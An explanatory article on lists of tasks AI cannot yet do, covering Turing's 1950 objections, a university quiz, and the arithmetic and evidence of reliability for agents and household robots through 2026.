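# Tasks AI systems cannot yet do reliably, and what lists of them show about the limits of AI

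## What are lists of tasks that AI cannot do, and who makes them?

A task list is a set of tasks that someone has said artificial intelligence (AI) cannot do as of a stated date. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, collected one in 1950, six years before a workshop at Dartmouth College adopted the term "artificial intelligence". Critics, teachers, forecasters and engineers have written them ever since. The tasks usually vary widely, from playing bridge and giving legal advice to driving through a city and emptying a dishwasher. Some lists contain only tasks that AI fails at. Others, including the version that most students of the subject meet, also contain tasks it can do, and the reader has to sort them.

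The lists matter partly because people have used them to define the field. According to an old joke, AI is anything computers can't do yet. The opening lecture of one Canadian course includes the joke, followed by a correction that AI is really anything computers couldn't do 30 years ago.

### A quiz with thirteen items

That course was Simon Fraser University's *CMPT 310*, an introductory survey that Maxwell Libbrecht taught in autumn 2019. Like many AI courses, it followed Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and like many of those courses, it began with a quiz. A slide headed "State of the art" showed the question "Which of the following can be done now?" and 13 tasks. The table pairs each task with the answer the students received.

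| Task | Answer in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Play a decent game of table tennis | Yes |
| Drive safely along a curving mountain road | Yes |
| Drive safely along Hastings Street | Maybe |
| Buy a week's worth of groceries online | Yes |
| Buy a week's worth of groceries at Nester's | No |
| Play a decent game of bridge | Yes |
| Discover and prove a new mathematical theorem | Maybe |
| Design and execute a research program in molecular biology | Maybe |
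| Give competent legal advice in a specialized area of law | Yes |
| Translate spoken English to spoken Swedish in real time | Yes |
| Converse successfully with another person for an hour | No |
| Perform a complex surgical operation | Maybe |
| Unload a dishwasher and put everything away | No |

Two pairs of items keep the goal the same but change the surroundings. The answer is yes for driving on a mountain road but maybe for driving on Hastings Street, a busy city road, though a human driver might well find the mountain road harder. Shopping on a website is also a yes, but shopping at Nester's, a supermarket, is a no.

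A similar exercise in the textbook, as worded in its online exercise bank, aimacode, asks students to search the research literature to find out whether computers can currently solve each task. For the tasks computers cannot yet solve, students must also identify the difficulties and "predict when, if ever, they will be overcome." The slide omits both the literature search and the prediction.

The tasks differ too. The exercise has eleven, and all but one, writing an intentionally funny story, have a counterpart on the Simon Fraser slide. The exercise's two drives are through the centre of Cairo and through Victorville, a town in California, and its bridge task requires play at "a competitive level", while the slide's requires only a decent game. The molecular biology programme, the hour's conversation and the dishwasher are only on the slide.

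Russell and Norvig's *Instructor's Manual* (2010) gives teachers an answer key to the exercise, with reasons. They wrote that no robot of the time could shop at a market, because it would have to move through a crowd, recognise a wide variety of objects and pick up soft vegetables without crushing them. Engineers could nearly manage each of these skills separately, but combining them would take a major effort. They also answered no for driving in Cairo, because self-driving systems relied on regularities such as a centre line and cars that keep to their own side of the road. For driving in Victorville, they answered yes "to some extent".

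Two items, proving new theorems and performing surgery, have a yes in the 2010 key but a maybe on the 2019 slide. Russell and Norvig answered yes to theorems because a computer proof about Robbins algebras had solved a problem that had been open for decades. They answered yes to surgery because robots could already drill bone and tie knots better than people, but added that a doctor was always in command and that no robot could plan and carry out a complex operation on its own. Computers could still prove theorems in 2019, so the answers probably differ because the two sets of markers interpreted the items differently and allowed different amounts of human help for a yes.

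Teachers also rewrite the list. A University of Washington version adds making a car and making a cake in your kitchen, and specifies a heart bypass as the surgical operation. The quiz in *CS 188*, the AI course Russell taught at Berkeley with Dawn Song, had twelve items, including the television quiz game Jeopardy and folding the laundry, and the surgical operation no longer had to be complex. UT Arlington's *Artificial Intelligence* slides start with table tennis alone and add the other tasks one by one. There is no official list or answer key, so anyone who reports that AI has passed or failed "the quiz" has to say which version they mean and who marked it.

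### Turing's list of disabilities

These quizzes descend from a passage in a philosophical argument. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. Turing liked the game because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Players may boast about their strength or looks, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration.

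Turing's game consists only of conversation, so a machine might have to talk about a dishwasher but would never have to use one. In the classroom quiz, six of the 13 tasks plainly need a body of some kind, and the molecular biology programme needs one as soon as the experiments start.

Turing then took up nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. The fifth, which he called "Arguments from Various Disabilities", is the clearest example of a task list. The objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but says that nobody will ever make one do X. Turing listed some of the Xs people were proposing at the time. Some are traits of character, like kindness, initiative or a sense of humour. Others are closer to abilities, such as learning from experience, using words properly, telling right from wrong, making mistakes or doing something really new. A few are experiences,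 like falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream.

Turing remarked that people seldom offered any support for these claims, and he suggested that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. Nearly all are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose, and each becomes useless when that purpose changes slightly. The person concludes, mostly without noticing, that machines have to be like that. Turing called this "scientific induction", the same inference by which a burnt child comes to fear fire.

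Turing thought the sample was too narrow, because its thousands of machines all came from one short period of engineering. He compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. A list-maker who has seen only one decade's machines is in the same position, however many they have seen.

He also thought the machines in the sample all had very little memory. In his view, the complaint that a machine cannot behave in many different ways just meant that it cannot store much. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare, but the Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 binary digits. So at least one entry on the list described a limit of 1940s hardware that more memory could remove.

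Turing treated some items differently. He conceded that a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but called any attempt to do so idiotic. In discussing mistakes, he distinguished faults in the mechanism from false conclusions, and pointed out that a machine that generalizes from examples must be expected to get some conclusions wrong. He also doubted that success on any item would settle much. If people saw a machine do one of these things and were told how it worked, they would find the method "really rather base" because it must be mechanical. The joke about things computers can't do yet makes nearly the same point.

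### What the lists are for

Lists that look alike can have different purposes, and a list's purpose determines what would show it to be wrong. Turing's objectors wanted to prove something about all possible machines, while Libbrecht's quiz was about the machines of 2019.

The most ambitious use of such lists is to argue that AI is limited in principle. The clearest case is the mathematical objection, another of the nine, which rests partly on a theorem of Turing's own. For any given digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer at all. One such question is whether a second machine, described to the first, will ever answer "Yes" to anything. If the second machine is related to the first in a certain simple way, the first must fail. The theorem is sound, and no engineering can remove the limit. Turing replied that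 nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limits, and that a question which defeats one machine need not defeat another. Later critics, of whom the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the best known, relied less on logic and argued from what human skill is like.

A teaching quiz has a more modest aim: to get students to look at the evidence and notice that their sense of difficulty is a poor guide. It doesn't need to stay current. In *Exercises for Artificial Intelligence*, a Cambridge problem sheet, Holden (2022) warned students that their answers "might well be amusing" to them in twenty years. Answers can become outdated much sooner. AI Digest's *AI Can or Can't* (2024), an online quiz for the general public, now has a note saying that AI has continued to advance rapidly since its makers wrote the questions in August 2024, and directing readers elsewhere for the latest capabilities.

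Forecasting lists attach a year to each task. Class slides from Wellesley College give expert guesses of 2031 for retail sales jobs, 2053 for surgeons and 2066 for AI researchers. The guess for laundry is 2026, and the machine must fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. That wording is familiar from the surveys of AI researchers run by the group AI Impacts. Without such a standard, nobody could tell whether the forecast had come true.

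When two people bet on whether AI will be able to do certain tasks, money depends on what counts as success, so they have to agree on the wording before either knows the result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did this at the end of 2024, when they bet on ten tasks.

Some people name undone tasks to get others to do them. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered a prize for a driverless car that could cross 240 km of the Mojave Desert. According to Russell and Norvig, no car finished and the best covered 12 km. A year later five teams completed a 212 km course, though it had wider roads and fewer curves, and in 2007 the cars had to obey traffic laws among other vehicles in a mock city. The roboticist Benjie Holson has set a similar challenge for humanoid robots, using household chores. Sponsors choose tasks that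 look just within reach and then pay or challenge people to do them, so the speed at which these tasks get done is not representative of progress in general.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. An early example is TREC, a yearly evaluation that began in 1992 and tests how well programs find relevant documents in a large collection of text. Because a benchmark gives a number rather than a yes, maybe or no, researchers can see improvement long before a system does the task well enough. The drawback is that researchers work on whatever raises the score. Russell and Norvig, looking back over TREC and several other contests, concluded that "whatever you measure is bound to increase over time". They also cautioned that a system with a high score on one task may not be good at related tasks. A person who runs 100 metres in ten seconds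 is probably good at jumping too, but a Boeing 747 can cover the distance in 0.4 seconds and still be unable to clear hurdles.

Governments have recently begun contributing to these lists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) assesses what general-purpose AI systems can do and what risks they bring. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel.

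### The systems behind the answers

In 2010, the answer to each item in the textbook exercise depended on a different system. A program called GIB played bridge, a robot played table tennis, and separate software gave advice on British social security law, but none of them could do the others' tasks. Much of the current argument about task lists concerns systems that one developer trains once and many people use for many tasks.

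The most familiar of these is the language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make its predictions fit real text better. Developers then train it further on example answers, human ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check, so that it tends to continue a question with a useful reply. Many current models also accept images and sound.

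A language model by itself only produces output. To buy groceries online, it has to become part of an agent, which is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools and is run by surrounding software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model the goal and a picture of the shop's web page. The model outputs a command, such as a click on the button for milk. The scaffold carries out the command, shows the model the new page, and repeats the process until the order is complete or something stops it. Russell and Norvig use the word "agent" much more broadly, for anything that acts in response to what it perceives, and in one exercise in the aimacode bank, students have to say which type of agent a thermostat is.

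Buying the same groceries at Nester's requires a robot. Engineers traditionally programmed a robot for one job in one setting. Robot foundation models are an attempt to do for robots what language models did for text. Developers train one model on broad data from many robots and activities, then adapt it to particular physical tasks. *RFM* (Lee, 2026), an introduction from the Korean laboratory LG AI Research, contrasts the "thinking brain" of a language model with an "acting brain" that perceives its surroundings and works through hardware. In a common design, the model receives camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "put the plates in the cupboard", and outputs a stream of commands to the robot's motors. A language model can give a sensible answer about where the plates belong, but getting them there also depends on the grip, the cupboard door and whatever is already on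 the shelf.

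## What does it mean to say that an AI system cannot do a task reliably?

The last item on the Simon Fraser quiz is unloading a dishwasher and putting everything away. The wording doesn't specify whose dishwasher it is, how long the job may take, how many plates may break or whether a person may step in. The task changes with these details, and AI may manage one version and fail at another.

### One dishwasher, many tasks

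In early 2026, the best evidence on whether robots could load and unload a dishwasher came from company demonstrations, which *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed for the research group Epoch AI. In the most complete one, a humanoid robot from the company Figure loaded and unloaded the machine, added detergent, started the wash, and moved glasses, bowls and plates between the sink, the dishwasher and the cabinets. It did not handle forks, knives or other small cutlery, and Figure had not shown it working in a new kitchen. A robot from the company Sunday did handle cutlery. Sunday also claimed transfer (success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data) to unfamiliar houses.

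The first row of the table is the easiest version of the task. Every other row adds one condition to it.

| Version | Evidence in February 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One known machine, larger dishes only | Figure's demonstration | Yes |
| Any machine in any kitchen | Sunday's claim about unseen houses | Unproven |
| Every item put away, cutlery included | Sunday's robot handles cutlery, Figure's does not | Partly |
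| No breakages | No published rate in the review | Unknown |
| Human speed | Figure's robot about 40% slower than a person, Sunday's at least four times slower | No |
| No human help | Figure's demonstration | Yes, for larger dishes |

Each of the five added conditions can apply or not, so one line on a quiz slide could describe 32 different tasks. Combining the rows as if one robot had done everything in them would also be a mistake. Figure's robot was faster than Sunday's, but only Sunday's handled cutlery.

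The condition about human help is easy to overlook because the result can look the same with or without it. *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (MarketWatch, 2026) describes how a reporter had humanoid robots from a company called Tau clean a flat in October 2026. Operators at Tau's headquarters, a few miles away, watched through the robots' cameras and steered them remotely, which is called teleoperation. Tau is open about this, and charges little for the service because it wants the recordings to train future models. The customer got the clean flat that Tau offered, but the visit is very little evidence of what AI can do, because people were controlling the robots.

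Whether an AI system can do a task reliably also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Rivière and Denain graded tasks on a five-step scale from early research to production deployment, and put cleaning a whole kitchen on the second step, "significant limits in lab". They judged that loading the dishwasher alone was approaching the third step, "validated in lab". Two people could therefore reach different answers about the same robots if one listed the task as "clean up after dinner" and the other as "load the dishwasher".

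### Ways of failing

Even for a fixed version of a system, "cannot" covers several situations. The simplest is that the system never succeeds, however often it tries. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, contains a class of task that comes close to this. Of the 13 agents that attempted each task three times, 11 did not get any task in that class right on all three attempts. The better of the other two got about 11% of the tasks right all three times. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so running the agent again helped little.

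More often, a system succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. It may also succeed but take too long or cost too much. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. This hardly matters for laundry, since the owner can go out while the robot folds, but in cooking a late step can ruin the meal.

Some systems lack the means to do a task, such as a language model asked to order groceries without a browser or a way to pay. Others lack permission, as when a hospital forbids a robot to operate alone, however skilled it is. A model may also refuse a task because its developers trained it to decline certain requests. A tester who marks a refusal as "cannot" has recorded the developer's policy and learned little about the model's skill.

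An informal poll gives a rough idea of which of these problems people run into. The pollster asked 166 people to name something they had not asked AI to do in the past week because it can't do it. The largest group of answers, 37%, concerned reliability, where AI attempts the task but fails too often, as when it has to give the exact source of a fact. Another 27% concerned reach, where AI lacks access to the tools, data or accounts it needs, as in booking a holiday. 12% named things that need a person to be there, such as attending meetings, and 14% said AI can do everything.

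This is weak evidence. The respondents were whoever the pollster happened to ask, and the pollster decided which group each answer belonged to. Even with a random sample of 166, the margin of error on the ten-point gap between reliability and reach would be about 12 points, so the order of the top two could be due to chance. The question asked about things people had not tried that week, so some answers may describe last year's AI.

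### The arithmetic of reliability

Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, even if it doesn't usually do it. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed across the range of conditions the task covers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) measures capability as the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and reliability as the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, these chances over k attempts are 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. An agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time will therefore get at least one of three rebookings right about 97% of the time, but all three only about 34% of the time.

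The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time widens quickly as the number of attempts grows. The company Physical Intelligence averaged 52% success on a set of difficult manual tasks. A robot with that success rate would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time, but all five times only 4% of the time. A company that films five attempts and publishes the best one will therefore nearly always have a video of a success.

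The task determines which of the two numbers matters. A mathematician who wants to prove a new theorem needs one correct proof, and if a computer can check the proofs, failed attempts waste only time and money. A surgeon can't repeat an operation five times and keep the best result. The quiz lists both tasks together and uses the same question for each.

The same multiplication applies within a single attempt. Suppose a dishwasher holds 40 items and a robot puts each one away correctly 99% of the time. It gets all 40 right in about 67% of loads (0.99⁴⁰), so roughly one load in three contains a mistake. At 99.9% per item, 96% of loads have no mistakes. To complete 99 loads out of 100 without a mistake, the robot could fail on only about one item in 4,000.

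These sums assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but real systems don't behave that way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested language models on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the final records had every required change and no others. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts, almost the same rate as the robot. If the assumption held, the model would have solved practically every task at least once and practically none all 20 times. Instead, it never solved about 11% of the tasks and solved another 11% or so every time.

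So when some tasks are harder than others, the simple formulas overestimate eventual success and underestimate consistency. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts. If every attempt had that same independent chance of success, it would succeed all 20 times on about 0.03% of tasks, but Li and colleagues recorded 47.5%. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts, only nine points fewer, but it succeeded all 20 times on just 17.6% of tasks. Its failures were spread over many more tasks, which makes it much harder to rely on than Claude Opus 5. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents showed a large gap with only three tries per task. Their scores for solving a task all three times were one-half to one-third of their scores for solving it at least once.

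*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores this kind of consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and averaging the results across tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, although both have an average success rate of 50%. The consistent agent is more useful because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

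Repeating an identical task is also too easy a test of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a reliable agent should cope when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a database returns its columns in a different order. They also argue that an agent's stated confidence should match its results and that its failures should do limited harm. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that these qualities improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more.

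High reliability takes many trials to demonstrate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication they have never seen may still be a real risk. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a rule that Eypasch and colleagues credit to Hanley and recommend when n is above 30.

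To show 99.9% reliability, a robot maker therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4,700. A single robot doing one load a day would take more than eight years to complete 3,000 loads.

The trials also have to cover the whole range of the task. Rivière and Denain describe a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing the quality check. This is excellent evidence that the robot can fold towels reliably, but little evidence that it can fold jeans. Similarly, three thousand loads without a failure in one kitchen would be little evidence of how a robot would do in the kitchen next door.

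By the same reasoning, a few failures prove little. A system that fails every one of n attempts could, at 95% confidence, still have a success rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This upper limit is 95% after one failure, 63% after three and 26% after ten. A single failed attempt on a chatbot is therefore very weak evidence that a task belongs on a list of things AI cannot do.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

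Saying that an AI system cannot do a task means that no way of using it works, but people who say this have tried only a few ways. One genuine success is enough to show that the system can do the task, because only one way has to work.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives three reasons, apart from lack of skill, why a model might miss a single test item: its output varies from run to run, the question is ambiguous, or the marking program misreads the answer. So a tester who wants to diagnose a weakness has to find the same failure across many similar items.

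Other failures come from poor elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and spending that testers use to get a system's best performance on a task. A clear example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school students. In one evaluation on those problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%, even though the testers used a method meant to raise the scores. A reader could easily have concluded from these scores that the models could not do Olympiad mathematics.

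*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that researchers put the same three models into a procedure that repeatedly checks and refines a draft proof, and that the procedure solved five of the six problems with each model. The gain came from how the researchers used the models. Memorized solutions cannot explain it for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, because their developers released both before the contest.

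Sometimes a language model fails a task only because it runs out of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They gave six models a much higher limit than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from one million to ten million tokens raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points, though they used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, the gain was 11.9 points.

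A larger token budget does not always help. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to ten million, and the score rose by 0.3 points. A failure that persists after a 600-fold increase in budget is better evidence of a real limit than one that nobody has tried to overcome. It still isn't proof, since different tools or a different way of dividing up the budget might work where more tokens did not.

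Strong elicitation can also make a system look better than it would in ordinary use. In these experiments a model could submit up to 999 answers to a problem and got credit if one was correct. In half the runs, the software also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A user with a question that nobody has answered yet can't get such feedback. In part of their analysis, McFadyen and colleagues guard against flukes by counting a task as within a model's abilities only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Even so, a score obtained this way measures capability, and a user who asks once should expect worse results.

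A harder objection is that the helper may be doing the task. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes experiments in which a stronger AI model wrote scaffolds to help a weaker one solve puzzles about what people believe and intend. The weaker model improved a great deal, but the stronger model had worked out the structure of the puzzles in advance and built it into the scaffolds, so much of the reasoning was done before the weaker model began. It is fair to count this as a success for AI, since both models are AI, but it would be misleading to credit the weaker model alone.

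A person can also do the part of a task that an AI system cannot. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, helps to assemble a simple IKEA shelf, but Rivière and Denain note that a person drives all the screws and that the final plank has handles made for the robot to grip. A result like this is useful only if the report of it describes what the person did, which tools the system had, how much it could spend and how many attempts it made.

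### Which human is the standard?

Most task lists compare AI with people without specifying which people. The quiz uses inconsistent standards. For unloading a dishwasher, which any adult can do, the machine only has to match an ordinary person, but it has to match a trained person on the items about bridge, new theorems, molecular biology, legal advice, spoken Swedish and surgery, which most adults would fail.

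Rivière and Denain state their standards explicitly, and even within their one careful review, the standards vary by task. A robot that assembles furniture may take up to four times as long as an average person. One that sorts parcels has to be good enough to replace the worker at that position. A laundry robot may be ten times slower than average, but its folding has to satisfy an average person. A cooking robot need not be as reliable as an average human, but a robot that picks items in a warehouse must succeed more than 99% of the time. Researchers who measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete often require only a 50% success rate. None of these standards is wrong, but the same performance could pass under one and fail under another.

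It is reasonable to compare an AI system with whoever would otherwise do the task, whether that is an average person or an expert. Perfection is harder to justify as a standard, since people also make mistakes. Still, engineers in some fields demand more of machines than of any individual. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming this through testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft. Aviation and nuclear engineers therefore also analyse in advance how each part might fail and what would follow.

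For household tasks, the consequences of a mistake probably matter more than the comparison with people. A robot that handles 40 items a day at 99% reliability will make about 146 mistakes a year. Most owners would put up with it leaving 146 spoons in the wrong drawer, but few would keep it if it broke 146 glasses.

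## Can a robot unload any dishwasher?

At the start of 2026, Figure had filmed a robot unloading one dishwasher, but nobody had shown a robot that could unload any dishwasher it was given. By December household robots had improved a great deal, but most of the measured progress was in folding laundry, and the evidence on dishes still came mainly from company videos.

### Where household robots stood in February

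Rivière and Denain sort tasks into five stages. At the "early research" stage, robots have shown only fragments of a task. At the next stage, "significant limits in lab," they have shown individual skills, but only under severe constraints. A task is "validated in lab" when robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled conditions with reasonable reliability. "Pilot deployment" means real use in a limited area or for limited purposes. "Production deployment" means commercial use that has proved its economic value and meets the safety and quality standards of its field. Rivière and Denain rated the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, and ignored robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator.

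None of their six household tasks had got past the third stage.

| Household task | Stage in February 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on mixed clothing |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Dependable success at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot that does the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Lifting the bag out of its indoor bin and closing it |
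| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Good aim, and any test on new plants |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | A complete pasta dish or salad |

Cleaning a kitchen consists of three jobs: loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning other items and putting them away, and clearing the surfaces. Figure's robot did the first job. Robots from Physical Intelligence moved dirty items to the sink, cleaned a greasy pan, wiped surfaces and put utensils in drawers. Physical Intelligence claimed that its robots did some of this in homes that were not in their training data, but it did not claim this for the pan.

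Rivière and Denain suspect that robots cope more easily with a new home than with familiar objects in an unfamiliar state. A dishwasher may be nearly full or nearly empty, and the food on a plate may be fresh or dried on. Even a robot that worked in only one kitchen would encounter these differences every evening, but as of February nobody had tested robots on them.

The best evidence on how robots handle new homes came from bedrooms. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes and had it make beds, put clothes in laundry baskets and put other things away in homes it had not seen. It did nearly as well as a comparison model whose training included the test homes, so a new bedroom may not be much of an obstacle if the training data is varied enough. But the robot often failed at its first try, which is a much bigger problem when it is picking up a wine glass than when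 it is picking up a shirt.

Laundry results depended on the garment. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about five times as long as a person to fold simple items and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

Cooking received a low rating partly because Rivière and Denain's definition of the task included learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no system had attempted. Robots had already made a peanut butter sandwich and an omelette, and professional chefs were using a robot called Zippy to cook meat, though people peeled and cut its ingredients.

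### Laundry moves into homes

Companies had good reasons to begin with laundry. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, gives the roboticist Ayanna Howard's explanation that dropping a garment usually does no harm. The robot can also stay in one place while people bring the clothes to it. Cloth is hard to handle because it creases and changes shape. A plate keeps its shape, but it can break if the robot drops it, and then the robot can't try again.

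Earlier laundry-folding machines failed commercially, even though mistakes in folding laundry do little harm. The company behind Laundroid, a folding machine priced at $16,000, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. A rival, FoldiMate, appeared at several trade shows but never reached customers.

Sunday published unusually detailed results in July 2026 for Memo, its wheeled household robot. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports 785 attempts to fold garments in rooms new to the model. Memo folded and stacked the garment without help in 778 of them, or 99.1%. Sunday's own annotators graded the attempts using rules the company had fixed beforehand, and a second annotator checked each grade.

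The 99.1% success rate covers nine types of garment, from T-shirts to leggings. Sunday left out socks, bras, underwear and accessories because people normally pair, sort or hang them. Some of the nine types also had very few trials. Memo successfully folded all seven sleeveless tops, but a robot with a true success rate of 65% would also fold all seven about one time in twenty. The median fold took 2 minutes 13 seconds.

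Sunday credits the result to pretraining, the broad training a model receives before it is adapted to a particular job. Its engineers took models with different amounts of pretraining, gave each the same further training in folding, and tested them in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, with 50 trials for each success rate. The model with no pretraining succeeded 96% of the time in familiar conditions and 14% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Success in unfamiliar conditions rose to 90% with 12% of the pretraining data and to 100% with all of it. A viewer who saw the models only in familiar conditions would therefore have noticed little difference between the worst and the best.

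周 (2026) reported on 4 December, in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, that Memo was next tested for several weeks of the autumn in the homes of 20 households from Sunday's waiting list. Sunday did no extra training for these homes. Memo carried out 121 folding tasks and handled 1,860 garments, and residents could have it sort more than 20 types of clothing into four piles. None of the hardware broke down.

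Memo also worked without remote control for 99.8% of the task time. This figure measures autonomy rather than success, because the time a robot spends crumpling a shirt and putting it on the wrong pile still counts as autonomous if no one takes over.

The figure is still impressive. At the average speed Sunday reported in July, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, and 0.2% of that is less than nine minutes. Since the average intervention lasted just under three minutes, operators probably took over only a few times. The reported figures don't include how many garments Memo folded properly. If July's success rate held, Memo would have failed on about 17 of the 1,860, and about one mission in eight would have included a failed fold, which a family can easily tolerate.

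Sunday also prepared extensively for the trial, running more than 4,400 hours of tests on over 2,000 garments and putting each robot through 50 hours of hardware checks. It updated the software about once a week during the trial, so families did not use the same version throughout. Even so, folding everyday clothes now meets Rivière and Denain's description of pilot deployment, one stage higher than in February.

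Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a much worse figure from Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Both figures can be right, because Sunday measured one chore within limits it set itself, while the Stanford figure covers household tasks in general. Sunday argues that a robot that does a few valuable chores reliably may be more useful than one that does every chore with 60% reliability. That is probably true for a buyer, but the folding result doesn't show how well household robots work in general.

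For the other chores, the later evidence is mostly products and announcements. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave began taking orders in July for Isaac 1, a robot designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms, at $7,999 or $449 a month. In October ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) introduced a robot that, according to its maker, can load washers and chop vegetables. Chopping is part of the preparation people had to do for Zippy. In March Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, which a robot would need to keep track of what it had done while cleaning a whole kitchen. These reports suggest where the companies are heading, but none includes a success rate that could move its chore up a stage.

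In Tau's teleoperated cleaning service, a person does the seeing and deciding for the robot. If an operator can empty a dishwasher using the robot's hands, then the hands are good enough for that dishwasher, and the remaining problem is control. Tau's recordings of its operators may help solve that problem. Sunday collects comparable data without a robot by sending people sensor gloves to wear while they do their own housework.

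### Fifteen chores chosen to be hard

Sunday picked the chore for its test and wrote the rules. A list written by an outsider is a better test of a general-purpose robot, and Benjie Holson published one in September 2025. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (Holson, 2025) sets 15 chores in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold medal. Holson demonstrated the chores himself, and he worried that people would see a robot fold laundry and conclude that the same methods could do anything.

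The usual method at the time was learning from demonstration. An operator steers a robot through a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copy. Engineers then train a neural network to imitate the recordings.

Holson thought this method had four weaknesses. The operator couldn't feel the forces at the robot's wrists and could do little more with its fingers than open and close them. The robot had no sense of touch. Holson estimated from videos that it was precise only to about one to three centimetres. Folding towels doesn't require any of these missing abilities, because a simple pinch is enough, a camera can show whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimetre does no harm. So Holson chose chores that he thought did require them.

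A winning entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. He expected someone to win some of the bronze medals in the first month or two, and the hardest chores to take a year or 18 months. But for one of the hardest, hanging up a dress shirt, his written guess was three to ten years.

IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025, for going through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. On 22 December, about three and a half months after Holson posted the list, Physical Intelligence published its attempts at 11 of the chores. The table shows the standings soon afterwards.

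| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with round knob: IHMC | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
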